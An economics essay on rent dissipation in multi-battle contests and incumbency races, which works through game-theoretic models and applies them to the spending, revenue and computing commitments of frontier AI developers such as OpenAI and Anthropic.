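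To see why, choose a lead k so large that the player behind has almost nothing to hope for. The longest part of the proof shows that such a lead exists even though the trailing player might be rescued by a reset. If the winning margin is k + m, a player that is k ahead still has to get through at least m − 1 lotteries before it can win. Each lottery resets the score with probability p, after which either player is equally likely to be the first to get k ahead. The chance that the other player never gets its turn in front is therefore at most

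(1 − p/2)^(m − 1).

This bound goes to zero as m grows, so both players almost certainly spend some time in a hopeless position, and the first half of Theorem 4 then completes the argument. With a 10% chance of a reset, the bound falls below 1% only after 90 lotteries.

Short contests are different. With a margin of two and lottery battles, total effort is exactly 62.8% of the prize, whatever the probability of a reset. A reset can matter only after a battle fought at a level score, because the next battle either ends the contest or levels the score anyway. If the chance of a reset is one half, winning the battle at a level score is worth half as much, so both players put half as much effort into it. But they also have to fight it twice as often, so total effort stays the same.

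At a margin of three, the players spend 63.2% of the prize without resets, 65.2% if the reset probability is 10%, and 69.4% if it is 50%. At a margin of ten, they spend 74.9% if the reset probability is 10% and 87.1% if it is 50%. With a margin of ten and a 50% reset probability, the contest takes more than a thousand battles on average, because the winner needs at least nine lotteries in a row without a reset. In this model, players spend nearly all of the prize only in contests far longer than any sequence of AI models so far.

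Resets break exchangeability because they make the order of wins affect who leads. If A wins, the score resets and B then wins, B leads, but A would lead if B had won first and A second. The case of a margin of two shows that a rule can make order matter without raising spending.

Breaking exchangeability can even lower the share of the prize that is spent. In a race to three points where the first battle counts double, the winner of that battle is immediately in the same position as a player leading 2-0 in a best-of-five, which is worth 97% of the prize. Both players fight hard over the first battle and then nearly stop, spending 51.5% of the prize in total. In an ordinary best-of-five, where every battle counts equally, they spend 63.8%.

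Proposition 3 rules out near-total spending only under exchangeability. Without that assumption, spending rises in the cases above when later wins can undo earlier ones, but falls when the rule gives extra weight to the first win.

### Incumbents who have to keep defending

The iterated incumbency contest is the model that Deng and colleagues offer as a description of actual markets. It works as follows:

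1. A fair coin toss makes one player the incumbent and the other the challenger.
2. In each of N rounds, a shock from outside, such as a new technology or a change in consumer taste, reopens the competition with probability q. If there is no shock, the incumbent stays in place without a fight.
3. If there is a shock, the two fight a short contest of several battles for the incumbency, under a rule that favours the incumbent. For example, the incumbent may need to win only one battle, while the challenger has to win K battles before the incumbent wins any.
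4. Whoever is the incumbent after round N gets the prize. Nobody earns anything before that.

By Theorem 6, total effort approaches the full prize if the short contests favour the incumbent strongly enough and there are enough rounds.

We can solve the case of K = 2 with a shock in every round using numbers from the best-of-three. In the last round, the incumbent is like a player leading one-nil, with a position worth 43/64 of the prize, while the challenger's position is worth 1/64. The incumbent's shortfall from the full prize is 21/64, which is 21 times the value of the challenger's position.

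In the round before, the players compete for the difference between those two positions, 42/64 of the prize. The incumbent's value is 1/64 of the prize plus 43/64 of that difference, and the challenger's is 1/64 of the prize plus 1/64 of the difference. Each step back shrinks the gap between their values to 42/64 of its previous size, but the incumbent's value always falls short of the full prize by exactly 21 times the challenger's value. With many rounds to go, the gap approaches zero, and both values approach 1/22 of the prize, the only equal values that satisfy this relation. The players spend the other 20/22, or 90.9%.

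The multiple, M, measures how biased the short contest is. It is 3 if both players need one win, 21 if the challenger needs two and 903 if the challenger needs three. As rounds are added, total effort approaches (M − 1)/(M + 1) of the prize. The table gives total effort with lottery battles and a shock in every round.

| Wins the challenger needs | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
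| 1 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 89.6% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| 3 | 25.6% | 94.6% | 99.8% |

Short-lived leads waste nearly all of the prize only if they are also valuable. In the top row, the incumbent has no advantage and loses its position half the time, so leads are about as short-lived as they can be. But the players spend only half the prize, because incumbency is worth nothing until the last round and they don't compete for it before then.

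A strong advantage, however, takes a long time to have its effect. When the challenger needs three wins, it takes the incumbency only once in 176 attempts. Over ten rounds the players spend about a quarter of the prize, well below what they would spend in a single lottery battle. Rarer shocks also delay the effect. With K = 2 and a shock in one round out of ten, total effort over ten rounds is 27% of the prize.

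The bottom row also shows that near-total spending doesn't require the leader to fall, which the second half of Theorem 4 left open. With 100 rounds, the players spend 94.6% of the prize, although the first incumbent has a 57% chance of never losing its position. If the challenger needs four wins, and the contest has enough rounds for spending to reach 95% (about 46,000, which is unrealistic), that chance rises to about 75%. It gets closer to 100% with each extra win the challenger needs. Spending to fend off challengers can use up the prize even if nearly all of the challenges fail.

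If the same AI developer has stayed in front for years, that does not by itself show that it is keeping its rents. We would also need to know whether its lead lets it spend less, or whether it has to defend the lead again with every new generation of models. How long leads last at the frontier is a question for later evidence.

### The Red Queen comparison

Deng and colleagues present this model as an explanation of the Red Queen effect. The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed in 1973 that species have to keep adapting just to hold their position relative to others. Deng and colleagues argue that a firm whose environment keeps changing likewise has to keep investing to hold its position. Their biological examples include parasites that mutate to evade a host's immune defences and the finches of Daphne Major in the Galápagos, where large-beaked birds displaced small-beaked ones after a drought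 changed the supply of seeds. Their business examples are Nokia, Kodak and Blockbuster, which dominated feature phones, film photography and video rental until new technology changed what customers wanted.

These cases show that a change in the environment can destroy a lead, as the model assumes, but they include no estimate of how much anyone spent relative to the prize. The business cases also fit the model's rules only loosely. In the model, the same two players meet in every round, and a deposed incumbent returns as the next challenger on the same terms as anyone else. The three companies had earned profits for many years before the shock, whereas in the model only the last incumbent receives the prize.

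The model also leaves out discounting, so a prize a hundred rounds away counts in full. Firms usually value distant profits less than near ones, and the contests with the highest spending are those in which the prize is furthest away.

### When incumbency pays in every period

Konrad's survey covers an older kind of incumbency contest that looks similar but led him to emphasize the opposite. He simplifies a 1998 model by Joerg Stephan and Heinrich Ursprung. An incumbent and a rival fight a lottery battle in every period, and the winner collects a prize of 1 for that period and becomes the next incumbent. The loser leaves for good, and a new rival arrives from an unlimited pool.

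Let δ be the discount factor, the value today of 1 received next period. Konrad finds that being the incumbent is worth 1/(4 − δ), and that each player spends this same amount on every fight. With δ = 0.9, an asset that pays 1 every period is worth 10 if nobody ever contests it. But winning a fight is worth only 1.29, which is the current payment of 1 plus the discounted value of being the incumbent in the next fight. Each player therefore spends only 0.32 per fight, which is another example of the discouragement effect. Konrad concludes that contests may be much less wasteful if owners have to defend their property repeatedly.

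That conclusion depends on comparing the spending in one contest with the value of the whole asset. *Enduring Rents* (Aidt and Hillman, 2008) adds up the spending across contests instead. In its model, the winner of a rent keeps it from one period to the next with some probability, and otherwise the rent may come up for a new contest or disappear for a time. The paper shows that if total spending in each contest equals the value of what is then at stake, insecure ownership does not change the share of the rent wasted over time. The players spend less on the first contest, but spending on later contests uses up the rest.

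Measured the same way, the two players in Konrad's example together spend 0.645 per period, out of a payment of 1. In a single lottery battle for permanent ownership, worth 10, they would spend 5, or half. Repeated fights therefore waste a larger share of the rent, even though the spending in each one is small compared with the value of the asset. Even so, the share wasted in this model never exceeds two-thirds, however patient the players are.

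Payment in every period is not what keeps it there. Mehlum and Moene (2005), in *Fighting against the odds*, also pay the incumbent in each period, but the same two rivals keep fighting, and whoever wins gains the advantage of incumbency. They have civil wars in mind, where a rebel group that takes power also takes control of the army and the police. In their model this advantage is a lower cost of fighting. If the incumbent survives each fight with probability ρ, the share of the rent wasted is

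2ρ(1 − ρ)/[1 − δ(2ρ − 1)].

With ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.8, the two sides waste half the rent. They would waste only 18% if the cost advantage belonged permanently to one of them, whoever was in power. They waste more when the advantage passes to the winner because both sides then have more to fight for, whereas a permanent advantage mostly discourages the weaker side. As δ approaches 1, the wasted share approaches ρ, so if the incumbent survives nine fights in ten, very patient rivals waste close to 90% of the rent. The share approaches 100% if ρ also approaches 1.

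For a given δ, waste rises and then falls as the incumbent's advantage grows. Mehlum and Moene (2016), in *Unequal power and the dynamics of rivalry*, explain this with the children's game King of the Hill. A higher hill makes being king more valuable, which intensifies the fight, but it also makes the king harder to dislodge, and beyond some height the challenger practically gives up. The formula puts the peak at 62.5% of the rent for δ = 0.8 and at 88% for δ = 0.99. Rivals who discount the next round by a fifth (δ = 0.8) therefore waste no more in this model than they would in a long tug-of-war.

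## How the result changes when spending decides battles, rivals are unequal or each battle pays

The ceilings on spending in best-of-K contests and tugs-of-war depend on luck helping to decide each battle. In an even lottery battle, each player expects to keep a quarter of its stake, and the unspent part of the prize comes from that quarter. If the higher spender always wins, an evenly matched player expects to keep nothing, and two equal rivals can spend the whole prize even under an exchangeable rule.

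### An even battle without luck

Suppose two players compete in a single all-pay auction for a prize of 1. Neither can settle on a fixed amount, because if A always spent 0.3, B could win every time by spending slightly more, and A would then want to outspend B or spend nothing. In equilibrium, both players choose at random, with every amount between 0 and 1 equally likely. A player who spends x therefore wins with probability x, so its expected profit is x − x = 0 whatever it spends. Each player spends 1/2 on average, so their combined spending equals the prize on average.

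That figure is an average over many contests. In half of them the two players together spend more than the prize, and in one in eight they spend more than one and a half times the prize. Expected spending can't exceed the prize, though, because a player can always spend nothing and lose nothing.

A battle can involve quite a lot of luck and still use up the whole prize. If each player's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its spending, a player who spends twice as much as its rival wins four times in five. When the prize is worth 1 and both spend 1/2, each expects 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, and neither could do better by spending a different amount. Konrad cites a more general result by Alcalde and Dahm (2010), that contests with only a little noise have equilibria in which players spend the entire prize. Deng and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that extra effort brings diminishing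 returns, so their limit on waste requires battles in which spending has a fairly weak effect on the odds.

### Discouragement and total waste together

Konrad solves a race with all-pay battles backward from the end, and a best-of-three is enough to show the pattern. If each player has won once, the last battle is an even all-pay auction for the prize, so each player's expected payoff, net of spending, is zero. If A leads by one win to nil, B expects nothing whether it wins or loses the next battle, because winning only levels the score. B therefore stops spending, and A collects the prize unopposed. This means the winner of the first battle gets the whole prize, so the two players' combined spending on that battle equals the prize on average.

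The same happens in any longer best-of-K contest between equals. With lottery battles, players in a best-of-three spend 33% of the prize on the first battle and 64% overall. With all-pay battles, they spend 100% on the first and nothing afterwards. The discouragement effect is as strong as it can be, since the laggard gives up after a single loss, but it doesn't reduce total spending. Whoever wins the first battle wins the rest unopposed, so the first win is worth the full prize and the players spend that much to get it.

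Konrad and Kovenock (2005), in *Equilibrium and Efficiency in the Tug-of-War*, found the same pattern there. Two equal players fight only when the score is level, and together they spend, on average, everything the winner stands to gain: the prize discounted for the time it takes to reach the finish. A player who is one behind gives up, because winning the next battle would only level the score, and a level score is worth nothing to either player. The leader then reaches the finish unopposed, however far away it is.

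### Unequal rivals

Suppose A values the prize at 1 and B values it at 0.5. B never spends more than 0.5, so A doesn't have to either. In equilibrium A picks an amount between 0 and 0.5 at random, while B spends nothing half the time and otherwise does the same as A. If the larger value is a and the smaller is b, expected total effort is

½b(1 + b/a),

which is 0.375 here. A wins three times in four and expects to gain 0.5, while B expects to gain nothing. A lottery battle between the same two players would draw 0.333 out of them, so all-pay battles are only slightly more wasteful at this level of inequality. If B's value is less than about 41% of A's, they are less wasteful than lotteries.

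A series of battles magnifies the difference between the players. Take a best-of-three with values of 1 and 0.9:

- At one win each, A expects to gain the difference of 0.1 and B expects nothing.
- If A is ahead, B gives up, so A's lead is worth 1.
- If B is ahead, A still has 0.1 to fight for, and B has to outbid it. B's lead is therefore worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

In the first battle, A's stake is 1 and B's is only 0.8, so A's advantage has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2. Each additional win the race requires adds another 0.1. In a race to ten wins, the advantage equals the whole prize, and B doesn't contest even the first battle.

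The table applies the equations in *Multi-battle contests* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2006) to different degrees of inequality. Each entry is expected total effort as a percentage of the prize's value to the stronger player.

| Wins needed | Equal players | Weaker player's value 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98.5 | 85.5 | 37.5 |
| 2 | 100 | 97.5 | 76.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | 96.5 | 66.7 | 0 |
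| 5 | 100 | 94.5 | 47.9 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | 89.6 | 0 | 0 |

Inequality between rivals matters much less in lottery battles than in all-pay battles. When the rivals' values are 1 and 0.9 instead of equal, the share of the prize used up in a best-of-three falls from 64.1% to 60.0% with lottery battles and from 100% to 76.1% with all-pay battles.

A player can be weaker even if it values winning as much as its rival does. Konrad and Kovenock show that a player who must spend more for each unit of effort behaves like one who values the prize less. A developer that gets less out of each dollar of computing would be discouraged in the same way.

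In a tug-of-war between patient players, a small advantage for one can be enough to stop both from spending. Let δ again be the discount factor, here from one battle to the next. In the equilibrium that Konrad and Kovenock derive, neither side spends anything from a level score if one player values the prize more than 1/δ² times as much as the other. That requires an advantage of about 11% when δ = 0.95 and about 2% when δ = 0.99. The threshold is the same whether winning takes a lead of two battles or two hundred. If the players did fight near a level score, they would keep returning to the same positions, and the stronger one would come out slightly ahead each time. For patient players those small gains add up to the whole prize, so the weaker player would gain nothing by fighting.

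The claim that rivals may spend many times what the prize is worth also depends on inequality. Konrad and Kovenock note that money already spent doesn't reduce a player's willingness to spend in the next battle, so a long and close series can become extremely expensive. In the best-of-three with values of 1 and 0.9, the two players could together spend up to 3.6 times the prize. But that requires very high spending in all three battles, and only 2% of contests reach a third. Expected effort is still 76% of the prize. Konrad and Kovenock suggest that such overspending may explain some very destructive wars, though in their model these wars would happen rarely and by accident.

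### When rivals don't know each other's strength

These results also assume that each player knows exactly how strong the other is. Suppose instead that each player's ability t is a random number between 0 and 1 that only that player knows, and that each unit of money buys t units of performance. The better performance wins a prize of 1. In equilibrium, a player of ability t spends t/2 and wins with probability t, so it expects to keep t/2. On average, each player spends a quarter of the prize, so together they spend half.

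That is exactly what two equal players spend in a lottery battle, although here nothing random happens after the players choose their efforts. A strong player doesn't have to bid away its whole advantage, because its rival is probably weaker. The saving depends on how much abilities vary. If both players know that each ability lies between 0.9 and 1, together they spend 97% of the prize.

*A tug-of-war team contest* (Hafner, 2017) studies a longer contest with this kind of private information. In each round, one member of each team competes in an all-pay auction without knowing how much the opponent values winning. The contest has a single equilibrium in which each player's effort depends on the current lead and on how much that player values winning.

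### Prizes for single battles

A laggard may keep spending if each battle brings its own reward. Konrad and Kovenock give the example of Formula One, where each Grand Prix is worth winning apart from the championship points. In research, winning one stage might lower a firm's costs in its other products. For an AI developer, revenue from one generation of models would be such a prize.

Suppose two equal players compete in a best-of-five contest with all-pay battles, a final prize of 1 and a prize of 0.1 for each battle. When the score is level, they spend a combined 1.1 on the next battle on average. A player who is one win behind wins the next battle only 4.5% of the time, because the leader is defending the whole final prize while the trailing player is fighting only for the 0.1. A player who is two wins behind wins the next battle half the time, because the leader can lose it and still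 be ahead, so both players are fighting only for the 0.1.

Konrad and Kovenock conclude that a player who is far behind may catch up with considerable probability. This applies much more to winning single battles than to winning the final prize. In this example, a player who is down two battles to none wins the final prize only 1.1% of the time, because it must also win a battle when it is one behind. A longer race would give it more attempts at that battle.

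Players' expected total spending in this contest is 1.35, which is more than the final prize. They also collect about 0.35 in battle prizes, so on average they spend exactly what they receive. Comparing their spending with the final prize alone would make them look irrational.

### When losing is worse than not playing

In the contests so far, the loser gets nothing. Losing might instead be worse than never settling the contest. McAfee (2000), in *Continuing Wars of Attrition*, had in mind the browser war between Microsoft and Netscape, in which Netscape was fighting for its existence. He found that such a tug-of-war can end in a permanent standoff, which later writers call eternal peace.

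Suppose the winner gains 1, the loser loses 2, and an unfinished contest is worth 0 to each player. A player wins by getting two battles ahead, equal efforts leave the score unchanged, and the players hardly discount the future. If A gets one ahead, it can gain 1 by winning the next battle, while B can avoid a loss of 2. B therefore has more at stake and wins three times in four, and A's expected gain is zero. *Continuing Wars of Attrition* (Agastya and McAfee, 2006), a later version of the paper, describes the defender's behaviour as a last-ditch attempt to force a draw. Neither player gains by getting ahead, so both can spend nothing forever when the score is level.

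Peace is only one possible outcome. If both players expect a ruinous fight whenever the score is level, a level score is as bad as defeat, and a player who falls behind has no reason to try to catch up. The first battle then decides who gains 1 and who loses 2. The players spend 3 between them on average, three times the winner's prize, and each expects to do no better than if it had surrendered. As McAfee notes, both sides in such an equilibrium would like to leave the contest, but they can't because leaving counts as losing. The model doesn't determine which equilibrium the players end up in. Two AI developers that feared each other's dominance more than they valued their own could remain at peace, or they could spend far more than the prize.

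Peace also depends on the same decision-maker having to fight the later battles. *Eternal Peace in the Tug-of-War?* (Häfner and Konrad, 2016) replaces the single players with teams, and each team member fights only at one particular score. The peaceful outcomes disappear, because a member who pushes forward leaves the heavy fighting near the finish to teammates. Managers who expect to leave before the decisive battle might have a similar reason to keep pushing.

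Gelder (2014), in *From Custer to Thermopylae*, penalises the loser of a two-player race and finds that the laggard makes a last stand. The result depends on discounting. In an all-pay best-of-five with a prize of 1 and no penalty, a player who is two-nil down gives up. If the loser instead incurs a penalty of 2, and anything received one battle later counts for 10% less, winning the next battle is worth 0.18 to the laggard because it postpones the penalty. The leader has only 0.25 at stake, since it would still be ahead after a loss, so the laggard wins that battle 36% of the time.

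Once the score is 2–1, another loss would expose the leader to the penalty too, so its stake rises to 2.52 and the laggard's chance of winning the next battle drops to 3.6%. Gelder describes this as the leader defending a threatened lead. Close races become common when the penalty is large relative to the prize. Gelder and Kovenock (2017) tested this prediction in the laboratory in *Dynamic behavior and player types in majoritarian multi-battle contests*.

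### More than two rivals

In a single all-pay auction, three equal players each spend a third of the prize on average, so together they still spend all of it. If three players instead value the prize at 1, 0.9 and 0.8, the weakest stays out because it would lose money on average whatever it spent against the other two. Those two behave as if it were not there.

Agastya and McAfee cite a related result by Bulow and Klemperer (1999) for wars of attrition, in which a firm keeps paying for as long as it stays in. When only one firm can win, all but two drop out at once, even if each firm knows only its own costs. So an industry with several developers could become a contest between two fairly quickly.

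Sequences of battles are harder to analyse with three players than with two, because a player that loses a battle may care a good deal about which rival won it, so a single number no longer describes its stake. Small cases can still be solved. In a race to two wins between three equal players with all-pay battles, by the same backward argument as before, the players spend the whole prize on the first battle, and then both losers give up. With lottery battles, the players spend 77.6% of the prize in the same race, compared with 64.1% when there are two players.

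These examples don't show whether the three-player lottery figure stays below 100% as the race gets longer. Deng and colleagues' extension beyond two players is still a conjecture, and Konrad and Kovenock solve the race and the tug-of-war only for two players.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) models an industry in which many firms race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), each dividing its resources between speed and safety. Splitting the industry into more firms shifts resources towards speed, and above a critical number of firms they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. But this comparison holds the industry's total resources fixed, so it can't show how much of a prize's value firms would spend competing for it.

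### Is the AGI race an all-pay auction?

Many people argue that the race to AGI is an all-pay auction, because every developer pays for its chips and researchers whether or not it gets there first, and the winner takes nearly everything. Since bidders in an all-pay auction spend the whole prize, proponents conclude that it is rational to spend as much as the prize is worth. The comparison goes back at least to *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2018), which models the race as an all-pay contest to find policies that would prevent it from producing an unfriendly AGI.

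The conclusion that races waste almost all of their rents depends on more than everyone paying. Players in a lottery all pay too, but two equal players together spend only half the prize. The argument also requires that spending almost completely determine the winner, that the rivals be equally strong, and that each know how much the prize is worth to the other and how efficiently the other can compete for it.

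Even then, the rivals' combined spending equals the value of the prize on average, so with two developers, each spends half that value on average. "Rational" also means less than the argument suggests, because a developer expects to gain zero whether it spends nothing or the full value of the prize.

None of the assumptions fits AI developers closely. Research results depend partly on luck, but nobody has measured whether luck matters enough to bring total spending well below the prize. Developers also differ in computing power, revenue and staff, and in an all-pay race to five wins, a 10% disadvantage reduces expected spending to less than half the prize. They also can't see each other's best systems, and private information about ability keeps total spending below the prize.

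The argument treats the whole race as one battle. If each generation of models is an all-pay battle, equal rivals should spend everything on the first generation, and the loser should then stop. A developer that keeps spending heavily after clearly falling behind doesn't fit that prediction, unless revenue from each generation, fear of defeat or uncertainty about its rivals keeps it in the race.

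## Whether spending against a fixed prize is the right measure for AI developers

Rent dissipation is total spending divided by a prize that would exist even if nobody spent anything. A monopoly licence fits that description better than the AI market does. Developers spend much of their money on improving their models, and better models attract customers who would otherwise have bought nothing. High spending may therefore just be the cost of building a large industry. But some of each developer's revenue comes at a rival's expense, and developers who spend money to win that revenue are still in a contest.

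### Over-investment and rent dissipation

Suppose an industry that invests X billion dollars in computing can sell the output for 20√X billion dollars. A single owner would invest $100 billion, take in $200 billion and keep $100 billion. If two equal firms instead divide the revenue in proportion to their investment, each counts the revenue it takes from the other as a gain, so together they invest $225 billion, take in $300 billion and keep $75 billion.

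Over-investment compares what firms invest with the efficient amount. If efficiency means the highest joint profit, the two firms invest 2.25 times that amount. Rent dissipation compares their investment with the revenue they are competing for, and here it is 75%. But even the single owner, which has no rival, spends half its revenue, so a high ratio of spending to revenue is not enough to show waste.

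The table repeats the calculation for markets where revenue responds more or less strongly to investment.

| Rise in revenue from 1% more investment | Single owner's investment, % of revenue | Two firms' investment, % of revenue | Over-investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 80 | 90 | 1.8 times |
| 0.5% | 50 | 75 | 2.25 times |
| 0.25% | 25 | 62.5 | 3.4 times |
| None | 0 | 50 | No limit |

In the bottom row the prize is fixed, so the example becomes the lottery battle in which two players together spend half of it. A single owner would spend nothing to collect a fixed prize, so contest theory can treat all the spending as waste. In higher rows, over-investment is smaller but the share of revenue spent is larger. Converting an estimate of over-investment into an estimate of rent dissipation therefore requires knowing how much new revenue the investment creates.

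### The BIS model of the AI boom

*The AI investment race*, by Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul of the Bank for International Settlements, estimates over-investment in AI. In the paper, firms race for a share of the technology's revenue. The market is winner-take-most, so the prize is one of a few dominant positions.

Firms rush to commit capital early to get a head start. They fund this partly with debt and partly through circular deals, in which AI companies take stakes in one another. The boom lasts only if the technology proves very productive. If revenue disappoints, indebted firms sell their specialised hardware at the same time, and the fire sale adds to their losses. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and one firm's failure can bring down others with financial ties to it.

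The over-investment comes from what Rungcharoenkitkul calls a contest externality. A firm that invests more improves its chance of a dominant position at its rivals' expense, but doesn't count their loss as a cost. Rungcharoenkitkul sets the model's parameters from company accounts and disclosed deals, and finds investment of about 1.5 times the socially efficient level in a conservative baseline and about three times where demand is less elastic. The table above suggests why elasticity matters. If customers don't buy much more when prices fall, extra capacity creates little new revenue, and more of a firm's gain comes from its rivals.

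If investment is 1.5 times the efficient level, a third of it is excess, and if it is three times that level, two-thirds is. Neither fraction is the share of the rent that competition uses up. Both also come from a calibrated model that assumes, without testing, that AI is a winner-take-most market.

The BIS's *Progress and peril* (2026), a chapter of its annual economic report, comes closer to measuring dissipation. It uses a contest model to calculate the AI sector's net surplus, which is the total payoff minus the cost of investment. The surplus shrinks as competition drives investment up, and in bad scenarios it turns negative, meaning that firms have spent more than the whole prize. As in all-pay auctions, this can happen even if every firm expected to at least break even.

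A similar externality appears in the theory of creative destruction, where each innovator takes over the profits of the previous one. Stanford Economic Review's *The Economics Behind the AI Boom* (2026) applies that theory to AI and describes two ways a cheap competitor such as DeepSeek could affect the race. It could shorten how long a leader earns monopoly profits, which makes leading less attractive. Or it could make firms race harder, for fear of losing their place at the frontier altogether.

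### Who ends up with the value

The prize may also be smaller than the developers think. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, argue that most of the value of AI will go to others than the companies that build the models. A business customer can switch models by changing a setting, and has nothing like Facebook's network of friends to keep it from leaving. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit what the leading developers can charge. In their example, a million output tokens (the units of text in which developers bill) cost $1.15 from MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open model, and $25 from Claude Opus 4.6.

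The developers' suppliers are in a much stronger position. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite a projection that AI chips will take up 60% of the output of TSMC's most contested production line in 2026 and 90% in 2027, up from 9% in 2025. They expect TSMC, Nvidia and the three large makers of memory chips to collect much of the rent. Much of the rest should go to companies that reorganise their work around AI, because most organisations are not held back by the lack of a slightly better model.

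They also describe a trap that closely resembles rent dissipation. Developers have to put their profits into the next training run, or the others catch up. Their historical example is EMI, which invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s, reinvested its revenue to stay ahead, and needed a rescue by 1980.

In the contest models, players who know that the prize is half as large spend half as much, so the share they waste stays the same. That share rises only if they overestimate the prize. For example, two rivals in a best-of-three contest with lottery battles together spend 64% of what they believe the prize is worth. If it turns out to be worth half that, they have spent 128% of its value.

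Garicano and Saa-Requejo also give the main argument against their view, which is that a lead can reinforce itself. Google beat Microsoft in search without network effects, because more searches improved its results and better results brought more searches. They doubt that most AI developers can repeat this, since the most useful data usually stays with the customer, but they accept that it might happen in coding. The extreme case is a model that helps to build its successor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes this as the core of the business plan in the prospectus that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published before selling shares to the public. RAND, an American research institute, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for an early lead in AGI that becomes lasting, self-reinforcing dominance.

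Developers might also keep their customers without having the best model. Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, see the market settling into three groups: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google on its own. In their account, these groups compete to embed their combined products in large companies' operations. Customers would then find it hard to switch to another group.

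Anthropic's results since that essay count somewhat against a tight ceiling on prices. Garicano and Saa-Requejo noted a report that the company expected to return to losses later in 2026, but Mowshowitz puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Many customers were evidently willing to pay much more than the price of an open model. But an 11% margin is still thin for a supposedly dominant company, and two good quarters aren't enough to establish how large the eventual rent will be.

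### What developers earn and spend

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, puts its operating loss for the quarter at $10.9 billion, up from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, even though revenue had grown by about half. These figures imply that the company spent roughly two dollars for every dollar of revenue.

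How much OpenAI lost in 2025 depends heavily on the accounting. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reports a net loss of about $38.5 billion from audited accounts. That is more than the $34 billion the company spent, so much of the loss must come from accounting charges. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Faces $20 Billion Annualized Revenue Gap*, puts cash burn for the same year at $8.5 billion. A dissipation ratio for 2025 would be more than four times as high if it used the net loss instead of the cash burn.

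Anthropic's headline figures are even harder to interpret. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge. In the first half of 2026 it lost about $80 billion on paper, mostly because its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) rose in value. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) finds that, without such items, the company made an operating profit of $1.62 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion. The business also brought in $3.45 billion more cash than it used.

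Both companies have promised to buy far more computing than they now use. OpenAI has commitments of $750 billion through 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026*. Tully calculates that seven Anthropic contracts total $630 billion, more than nine years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, and Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. The cloud companies behind them are building on a similar scale. *Progress and peril* projects that the five largest will spend over $1 trillion on AI-related investment in 2025 and 2026 combined.

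These totals do not separate the cost of training the next model from the cost of running the current ones. Garicano and Saa-Requejo cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of training a frontier model has multiplied by about 2.4 each year since 2016. At that rate, it grows almost fourteenfold in three years.

### Costs that developers can't recover

In the contest models, players cannot recover the effort they spend. The same is true of researchers' pay and the computing used in failed experiments. It is only partly true of data centres and chips, because a developer that drops out of the race can still use them to serve customers or rent them out.

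World Commerce Review's *The tension between AI and productivity* cites a 2024 estimate that training hardware loses its full value in about eight and a half months, as better chips arrive. Developers can still use it after that to answer users' queries. Garicano and Saa-Requejo report that rental prices have risen more recently, even for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which suggests that old chips hold their value better than the estimate implies.

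Some of the hardware has already passed from one competitor to another. SpaceX, which owns xAI, the developer of Grok, rents computing capacity to Anthropic. The price is $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, according to SpaceX's prospectus, as quoted by capefearadvisors in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Either side can cancel on ninety days' notice, so Anthropic's firm commitment is less than $4 billion at any time, although a full year costs $15 billion.

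Tully reports that 70% of Anthropic's $630 billion in contracts, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable, so the company must pay whether or not it uses the computing capacity. But not all of this spending is racing effort, because customers are paying for a large part of the capacity. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned $11.6 billion from customers and spent $5.6 billion on computing.

Whether a developer can resell its capacity also depends on what its rivals are doing. While chips are scarce, one developer can easily find a tenant for its data centres. If several leave the race together because revenue is disappointing, they face the fire sale in Rungcharoenkitkul's model. The industry as a whole may therefore be unable to recover spending that looks recoverable for each firm.

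### One ratio under two prizes

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic are the only players. Blake reports that OpenAI projects a cumulative cash outflow of about $278 billion from 2026 through 2030. Anthropic brought in more cash than it used in early 2026, so this estimate treats its outflow as zero. Their combined effort, net of customer payments, is then about $278 billion.

A high estimate of the prize is $2 trillion, the top of the range Tully gives for Anthropic's expected market value. A low estimate assumes that the winner never does better than Anthropic did in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue of $16.8 billion a quarter at a margin of 11% gives a yearly profit of about $7.4 billion, so the business would be worth about $148 billion at twenty times profit.

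The second row of the table measures effort more broadly, as half of each company's computing commitments ($750 billion and $630 billion). This assumes that half of all computing goes into research on new models and the rest serves customers.

| Measure of effort | Low prize, $148 billion | High prize, $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Projected cash outflow, $278 billion | 188% | 14% |
| Half of computing commitments, $690 billion | 466% | 35% |

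Changing the measure of effort multiplies the share of the prize wasted by about 2.5, while changing the prize multiplies it by 13.5. Two developers would waste a smaller share of the high prize than they would in a single lottery battle, but they would waste much more than the full value of the low prize.

The figures in the low column are not a forecast, because companies that came to expect the low prize would cancel whatever spending they could, and part of the money buys hardware that keeps some value. The figures in the high column are probably too high. A company's market value is already reduced by the costs investors expect and by the chance that it loses the race, so winning should be worth more than $2 trillion.

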